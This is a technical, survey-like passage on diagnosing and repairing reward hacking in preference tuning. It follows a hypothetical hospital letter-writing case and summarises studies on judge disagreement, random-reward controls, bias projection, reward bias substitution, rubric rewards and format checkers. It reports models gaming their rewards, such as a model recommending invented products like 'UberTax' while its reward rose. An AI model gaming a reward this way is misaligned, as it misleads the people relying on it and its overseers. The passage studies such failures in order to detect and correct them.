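A separate label, "evaluator gaming", marks steps in which two judges' scores move in opposite directions. Despite the name, this pattern is not proof of gaming, since the judges may just disagree.

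The models were about the size of GPT-2, a very small 2019 model. Abahana trained them on prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, and by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Tracking 64 prompts across many saved versions of the models gave 1,920 steps, each from an earlier answer to a later one. In one step, where a user asked about tax software, the earlier answer named two real products and the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

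Averages hid many cases in which the reward rose while the judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 training set-ups, this happened on individual prompts but never in the averages. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, for example, the average reward fell and the judge's average score rose, but the opposite happened on 12 of the 64 prompts.

It is less clear how many of these cases are real failures. The first four counts in the table are nearly equal, roughly as they would be if the judge's score moved at random relative to the reward. The reward may have stopped tracking quality, or the judge may score similar answers inconsistently. In Abahana's study, each judge scored each answer only once, so the results cannot separate these two explanations.

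Results from the SFT and DPO reference models suggest that noise in the judging matters. In four of eight comparisons of their averages, the reward did not change but the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, most likely because the judges gave different marks to unchanged answers. In 418 of the 512 steps for these models, neither the reward nor the judge's score changed, so most of the answers were probably identical. This also weakens the finding that DPO produced no reward hacking.

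Abahana also trained a simple statistical model to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each step. It found 79% of the cases in the test data, but five in six of its warnings were false. Such warnings could help a developer decide which answers a specialist should read first. The test data came from the same prompts and training runs as the training data, so the warnings may be less reliable on other prompts or runs.

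A general helpfulness rating would be the wrong second measurement for the hospital, because a judge without the patient's notes cannot notice that a nodule has been left out. A specialist's checklist can replace the judge's score, and the classification works just as well.

### Controls that identify the cause

Any further training can cause new failures, so the supplier needs a comparison that leaves out the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same.

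One such control is extra SFT. The supplier trains a second copy of the SFT model on the preferred letters alone, for as many steps as the preference tuning took. Suppose 45 of the 60 new failures also appear in this copy. Imitating the preferred letters was enough to cause those 45, perhaps because the letters all open with a courteous sentence. The other 15 are more likely to depend on the contrast with the rejected letters, as in the DPO experiments where the end marker became less probable.

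The control also protects against overstating improvement. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tests a method for making a small model's choice of tokens more stable. Fine-tuning without the method already reduced unwanted changes by 22%, so the study compares its method with the fine-tuned model. A comparison with the original model would have credited the method with that reduction.

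Another control replaces the reward with random numbers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it on a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token. After SFT on Greek reasoning, the model left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions, and the answer leaked into the reasoning on 3.5%. They then trained the model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using several fixed-rule rewards and no human preferences or learned reward model. A fourth copy received random rewards on the same prompts for the same number of steps.

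| Reward | No answer line | Answer leaked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 24.1% | 3.53% | 73.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 3.61% | 74.0% |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 2.5% | 0.00% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus reasoning in the right language | 5.6% | 0.04% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus obeying requests to switch language | 2.8% | 0.02% | 77.0% |

Before training, the team committed to withdrawing any result that the random reward also produced. This was a sensible precaution because, in earlier work they cite, random rewards recovered most of the gain on models of this family. Here the copy trained with the random reward stayed close to the SFT model, so the content of the rewards caused the improvement in format.

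The random-reward control does not rule out that any equally large change to the model would have had side effects. Random rewards push the model in directions that tend to cancel out, so the random copy may have changed much less than the others. The rewards also included a term for the answer line, so the 2.5% shows that a model trained on a rule follows it on new questions, but it is not an independent measure of quality. For preference pairs, the equivalent control is to shuffle which letter in each pair is labelled "preferred".

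Comparisons also need to account for chance differences between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same SFT setup three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. Average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The accuracy rise in the table is smaller than this 7.7-point range, and the team does not claim it as a gain. They calculate that confirming a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version.

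The share of missing answer lines varied even more in those three runs, at 10%, 41% and 3%. The table has only one run per reward, but all three meaningful rewards brought the share below 6%, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Because of this variation, McNemar's test can't establish that tuning a fresh copy in the same way would produce the same balance of fixes and new failures. The 120 fixes and 60 new failures here are strong evidence only that these two models differ on patients like these.

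### Whether a residual measure is only another proxy

One objection is that a checklist of findings is also a proxy. It can miss a badly phrased warning or pass a letter that mentions the nodule only in its last line, so it may seem little better than the score it replaces.

The objection does not apply to some failures. If the hospital runs each record through its own filing software, a rejected record is the failure itself. The checklist for missing findings is a proxy, but nobody has trained the model to satisfy it. Optimising against a reward model favours letters that the reward model overrates, while the checklist's mistakes do not influence how the letters are written. Those mistakes can still be serious, but a supplier can estimate them by having specialists review a sample.

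If the checker catches 90% of bad letters and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, it will flag about 254 of the 1,000 tuned letters. We can recover the true failure rate by subtracting the 5% from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the two rates, which gives (0.254 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 24%. A win rate cannot be converted into a failure rate by a similar correction.

Measurements of remaining failures sometimes go wrong in ways that look convincing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe six such errors in their own work. One scoring program took the last option mentioned in an answer as the model's choice, which gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. Another read numbers in the English style, so it took the Greek "17.500" (seventeen thousand five hundred) for 17.5 and marked a correct answer wrong. In a third case, a default setting had switched off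 the models' reasoning. The team noticed only because a retest of the starting model showed 1.1% of answer lines missing, compared with 24% earlier.

*EvalSafetyGap* accepts that two measures can disagree because of errors in the target measure. It therefore asks researchers to repeat their measurements and to state in advance what would count against a claim that the proxy has failed. For the hospital, the claim would be that graders' preferences no longer track the quality of the letters. It would count against the claim if stronger tuning raised both the reward and the checklist results, on new patients and in several training runs.

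The survey also separates four levels of evidence: a symptom, an association between the symptom and repeated selection of models, an experiment that changes the suspected cause, and an account of the mechanism that survives competing tests. It uses causal language only for the last two. The count of 240 failures belongs to the first level, and the controls with extra SFT or random rewards belong to the third.

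A checklist loses its main advantage once the supplier trains on it or uses it to choose between versions of the model. It can still guide development, but the published failure rate then has to be measured on new patients, ideally by specialists who did not write the list.

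## Repairs and what each leaves behind

Suppose 240 of 1,000 tuned letters from the hospital's supplier are unusable. The right repair depends on why they fail. If the reward model underrates cautious wording, the supplier can try to correct the model's scores. If the graders' choices never reflected the missing findings, the supplier has to get that information from another source. If the software cannot file the records, the supplier can use a program to grade them.

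### Subtracting a bias from the score

As described earlier, a typical reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent an answer. Here $h$ is the list of numbers and $w$ the list of weights. Fein and colleagues, whose audit found biases in five reward models, looked for the direction in $h$ that corresponds to each bias. For hedging, they gave a reward model the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the lists for each version and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is the direction $p$. Null-space projection then removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

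$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\alpha = 1$ removes that part completely. Since the score is $w \cdot h$ (plus a constant in some models), it changes to

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly the answer hedges, and $w \cdot p$ is the number of points the reward model adds or deducts per unit of hedging. If a careful letter has a hedging value of 3 and the reward model deducts half a point per unit, projection restores the lost 1.5 points. The supplier does not have to retrain the reward model or collect new preferences.

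In the team's tests, the correction reduced length and hedging biases, and it reduced the bias towards certain answer positions in three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when all three biases were corrected together. The claim of no significant harm rests on a statistical test that rules out only a loss of 5 points or more, and Fein and colleagues note that 5 points is roughly the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the leaderboard.

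They also tried the length correction in best-of-N selection, where a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 64 answers to each prompt, correcting the scores improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In one test, the team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence mainly where they could identify the right answer. The table gives the correlation between the models' preference for high confidence and their ability to identify the right answer; higher is better.

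| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen-based (8 billion parameters) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-based | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama-based | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for the first reward model and cut it by more than half for the other two. A supplier therefore has to tune $\alpha$ for its own reward model, which requires cases with known answers.

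Projection did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, after which the models scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this only with side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. If a family doctor writes "probably just bronchitis" in the notes, a letter that repeats this may be wrong for one patient and right for the next. The direction encodes the letter's agreement with the doctor, but the correct score depends on whether the doctor is right.

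The preference for particular models' writing styles also remained. The team did not train a language model against the corrected scores, so its results do not show what such training would do.

### When one bias gives way to another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined that open question for a simpler correction, a penalty on length. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model (3 billion parameters) with GRPO on general chat prompts, using one of the Skywork reward models from the audit. The reward was

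$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

At $\lambda = 8$, an answer lost 8 points for every additional 100 tokens. The team trained four copies at each of three values of $\lambda$ and averaged their results.

| | Before this training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
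| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At $\lambda = 8$, the model also became more confident and answered far fewer open questions correctly. Neither happened at $\lambda = 0$, so the penalty, not RLHF alone, caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems.

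Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing the reward for one feature shifts optimisation pressure to another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging because hedging takes up tokens, while the reward model still favoured answers that sound sure.

The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and about 15 of those 19 extra points come from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The team did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, and did not count refusals. The four copies also differed considerably, and the 95% interval for the 41% figure was 29% to 52%. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

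Lamparth and colleagues also give a simple mathematical case that shows when a substitution should occur. Suppose a letter has a length, a degree of confidence and a usefulness, each varying in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward adds up all three. Under the formula for the optimum, taking length out of the reward changes the average of feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\text{length},\, j)}{\beta}$$

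The correlation is measured across the starting model's own letters. If letters with fewer hedges are shorter, length correlates negatively with confidence, so confidence rises. If longer letters mention more findings, length correlates positively with usefulness, so usefulness falls. With a correlation of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, usefulness falls by half a standard deviation.

A test of the reward model on a fixed collection of answers cannot reveal this, because the result depends on letters that are not in the collection. The team proves this with four starting models that all use the same reward model and the same correction. Any test on the fixed collection gives identical results for all four, even if it includes the true usefulness of every answer. Yet after tuning, two models improve and two get worse, and one model in each pair acquires a new bias. The proof needs test answers that differ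 in kind from the starting model's own. If they came from the starting model, a developer could in principle estimate the outcome by giving each answer the weight it would have after tuning.

Such a test can mislead, as it did with an earlier method by Huang and colleagues. The method estimates how the score rises with length over a whole set of prompts and subtracts that trend. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models, the average correlation between score and length over all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a developer chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation turned negative for the four newer reward models and, for three of them, was stronger than the original bias. In two cases the length-adjusted win rate fell, and in another, accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 3.6 points. Null-space projection did better in the same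 comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues also invented that method.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference tuning and concluded that none reported enough evidence to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence, agreement with the user and real quality in the tuned model's own answers, and repeating the test with a second starting model. They also suggest trying weaker versions of a correction. If removing half of the length bias helps and removing all of it hurts, the full correction was too strong. If every strength hurts, length was probably related to quality, as it would be in letters that need more words to report more findings.

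The hospital's supplier could add these measurements to its before-and-after count. Without them, a letter that used to say "suspicious for cancer" and now says "cancer" would pass, because it still mentions the nodule and is filed correctly.

### Writing down what a good answer contains

Correcting a bias does not help if the score never depended on the decisive finding. A rubric can make the reward depend on it directly. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, like those in Yan and colleagues' medical benchmark, but used for training. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

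For the patient with the cough, the criteria might be naming the nodule (weight 3), asking for an urgent appointment (3), giving the smoking history (2) and closing politely (1). The plain letter lacks only the polite close and scores 8 out of 9, while the polished letter omits only the nodule and scores 6. The correct letter now wins without any grader having to notice the omission.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric matters most where it separates very good answers from good ones. Their reasoning starts from the formula for the optimum. Suppose the starting model's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of the tuned model's answers that score above $s$ is then

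$$\frac{e^{1/\beta} - e^{s/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model takes 63% of its answers from the top-scoring tenth and less than 1% from the lower half. Mistakes in ranking two poor answers hardly matter, because the tuned model seldom writes either. A letter that leaves out the nodule does the most harm when polished writing lifts its score into the top tenth.

A weak model rarely produces top answers, so the team took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared the two highest-scoring answers from the stronger models and added or sharpened criteria to tell them apart. In the full version, the team repeated this step several times with a pool of 16 varied answers per prompt. For one patient with serious symptoms, two answers had tied under the first rubric. Only one of them met the revised rubric's requirement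 to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

The team used these rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model with GRPO. They measured win rates against Qwen's own post-trained version of the same size, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. HealthBench and PRBench are separate tests with criteria that experts wrote or vetted.

| Training | Health: win rate | HealthBench score | Finance: win rate | PRBench score |
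|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.8% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| SFT on a stronger model's answers | 25.8% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| GRPO, first rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| GRPO, rubric refined with strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 30.2% |

The win rates are the weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge would not affect the comparison of rubrics. Scores on HealthBench and PRBench also improved, and they do not have this weakness. In health, a rubric written from the prompt alone did no better than SFT, so the gain there came from the refinement.

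Even the best model still earned only about a third of the marks on the two expert tests. The comparisons that matter most to the theory are between answers from the stronger Qwen model. On these, the refined rubric picked GPT-4.1's preferred answer only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the first rubric. Ties count as wrong, so these figures don't mean the rubric did worse than guessing, but ties give no training signal.

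The refined rubrics also delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. With the first rubric, or one refined only once, the win rate and the expert score peaked early in a long training run and then fell quickly. With the more refined rubric, both stayed high for much longer before declining. A supplier would still have to decide when to stop training, and could not rely on the rubric score to do so because training optimises that score.

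A weighted average can also let minor points make up for a serious omission. A letter that names the nodule and closes politely but leaves out the urgency and the smoking history scores 4 out of 9. The letter that omits the nodule scores 6. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted average is not the best way to combine criteria and leave better methods to later work. The hospital's supplier could give a score of zero to any letter that omits the decisive finding. That would still depend on the rubric writer spotting the finding on page three. If the rubric writer misses it, the rubric has the same gap as the graders' choices.

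### Lending the reward model some expertise

In 2024, before rubric rewards became common, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, tried to give a reward model specialist knowledge without any specialist preferences. They took a general reward model and a language model fine-tuned on mathematics, both descended from the same Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They then averaged the two models' parameters:

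$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{specialist}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

The merged model kept the reward model's final layer, which produces the score, unchanged. At $\lambda = 0.35$, merging in one specialist model raised accuracy on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench from 68.2% to 85.2%, and merging in another raised it to 79.6%. When the merged reward model chose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 35.3% to between 40.5% and 40.7%.

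The same method did not improve accuracy in choosing among Python programs, which stayed at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues point out that few of the 16 programs were correct, which limited what any reward model could achieve by choosing among them. They report no significant loss in other areas, but accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons fell from 47.6% to between 44.5% and 45.6%.

Merging would appeal to a supplier that can find a medical language model more easily than a thousand hours of specialists' time. However, the two models must share an architecture, and Lin and colleagues did not test the method in medicine, law or finance, or use a merged reward model for RLHF. Merging might help a reward model recognise that a new nodule in a smoker is serious, but the original model's preference for courtesy or length could survive in the merged model. The team warns of this for biases in general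 in its ethics statement.

### Letting a program grade the format

A wrong format is easier to repair than a missing finding because a program can detect it. *REFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with such a program, which gives a response +1 if the format is right and −1 if it is wrong. The model is then trained on these rewards using PPO with a KL penalty, without human comparisons of answers at any stage.

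They also built FormatBench, a collection of ten tasks with 24,483 test items and a checking program for each task. Three of the tasks resemble what the hospital needs. In one, the model marks names in a text with matching tags. In another, it splits subtitles into lines of at most 42 characters, with at most two lines per block. In the third, it translates using prescribed terms, such as "rash" for the German "Exanthem".

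The team compared training with a simpler remedy: showing the model the checker's error message and asking it to try again. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model followed the required format.

| Version of Llama 3 | Name tags | Subtitles | Prescribed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 21.6% | 52.3% |
| Original, asked to correct its errors | 85.0% | 21.8% | 61.8% |
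| Trained on name tags | 96.7% | 20.7% | 58.5% |
| Trained on subtitles | 87.6% | 95.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on prescribed terms | 88.8% | 21.6% | 98.2% |

Each training run nearly solved its own task but did little for the other two. A supplier that trains its model to produce valid referral records should therefore not expect it to produce valid discharge summaries.

Asking for corrections barely helped with subtitles. It helped somewhat with prescribed terms, but the translation score fell from 32.2 to 17.7. Correction worked better with the larger GPT-3.5, raising the share of subtitles that met the format from 45.8% to 62.5% without reducing their quality. When the correction step also included written reasoning, that share rose to 72.3%, but the quality score fell from 40.6 to 23.0.

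The 95.0% for subtitles comes from a version of the training in which the model practised on the test questions themselves, though without seeing the correct answers. Yao and colleagues propose this version for cases where a company has a whole batch of documents and can wait for the results. It does not suit the hospital, which has to write letters for patients who have not arrived yet. A version trained only on separate data, including SFT on labelled examples, met the subtitle format in 75.5% of cases. It is still more useful for new documents, because it raised the quality score from 47.3 to 61.6, whereas practising on the test questions left quality roughly unchanged at 46.4.

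A program that checks only format would also give the full +1 to a complete record with nothing but "See notes" in its findings field, because the record is valid JSON. Yao and colleagues warn that training on format alone can produce well-formed text that has little to do with the request. In the process-diagram experiment, the penalty for invalid output did not reliably prevent templates. The supplier would do better to combine the format check with a rubric, and to give no credit for content in a record that cannot be filed.

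Automatic checks can also miss requirements that nobody wrote a check for. After training, the code-writing model in *RLPF* still sometimes violated the required interface, which no check covered. A test for the interface would be easy to add once someone had noticed the problem.

### When every sampled answer fails

As noted earlier, GRPO does not change a model whose sampled letters all omit the nodule and score alike. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, address this by also comparing prompts. For each prompt they calculate the average reward $\hat R(q)$ of its answers and compare it with the averages for the other prompts in the batch:

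$$A_{\text{global}}(q) = \frac{\hat R(q) - \mathrm{mean}(\hat R)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat R)}$$

Suppose the supplier's model writes six letters for each of three patients. All six are good for the first patient, half are good for the second, and all six omit the nodule for the third. The averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the third patient's letters each get a value of about −1.2. Training now makes those letters less probable, whereas ordinary GRPO would have left their probability unchanged.

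The comparison gives every letter for a patient the same value, good or bad, which would be a mistake for the second patient. COPO therefore mixes it with the ordinary GRPO comparison, depending on how much the answers to a prompt differ. It measures this with an entropy:

$$H(q) = -\sum_{\tau} p(\tau) \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the share of answers that reach the final result $\tau$. The comparison between prompts has more weight when $H$ is low, meaning the answers agree, and the comparison within the prompt dominates when $H$ is high.

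Han and colleagues report substantial gains on mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no human preferences or learned reward model.

COPO's formulas do little to correct a model whose wrong answers all differ. If six answers are wrong in the same way, $H$ is 0 and COPO makes all of them less likely. If they are wrong in six different ways, $H$ reaches its maximum of about 1.8, and nearly all the weight may go to the comparison within the prompt, which is zero because all six rewards are zero. A model that gives a different wrong diagnosis each time would therefore learn little from these cases.

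Making a bad letter less probable doesn't show the model what a good one looks like. If none of the model's attempts mention the nodule, penalising one letter may shift probability to another that leaves the nodule out in different words. SFT on a few example letters that mention it would give the reward something to reinforce.

### Training on the failures that turned up

The supplier already has 240 letters that failed, so the most direct repair is to have specialists correct them and train the model on the corrected versions. However, the model may learn little beyond those cases.

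In a comparable test, Lin and colleagues trained their reward model further on a small set of mathematics comparisons, as an alternative to merging it with a specialist model. Accuracy on that set rose from 84.4% to 90.2%, but accuracy on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%, and the model did not get better at choosing the best of 16 answers. Likewise, training on a small set of programming comparisons raised accuracy on that set from 76.2% to 89.3% but did not improve it on RewardBench's code pairs. Merging helped more on questions that neither the merged model nor the further-trained one had seen.

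Letters for the same 240 patients are therefore the wrong test of the repair. The model's letters vary between runs, and the supplier chose these patients because their first letters were bad, so some of the letters would pass on a second attempt without any further training. To test the repair, the hospital needs letters that the corrected model has written for new patients.

The supplier should also train a second copy on corrected letters for 240 patients picked at random. Suppose training on the failures cuts the failure rate on new patients from 24% to 17%, and training on the random letters cuts it to 18%. Almost all of the improvement then comes from having more good examples, and finding the failures contributed very little. If training on the random letters cut the rate only to 23%, the supplier would have good reason to keep searching for failures and training on them.

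Even a large improvement on new patients applies only to the kinds of failure the supplier counted. Lamparth and colleagues say their own recommendations have the same limit, because a correction that passes every measurement shows only that no new bias appeared in the measured features, and bias could still have moved to an unmeasured one. If the supplier counts missing findings and unreadable records, a repair could remove both and make the letters more certain than the scans justify. Specialists who read a random sample of letters without a checklist might notice this and could then add it to the next count.
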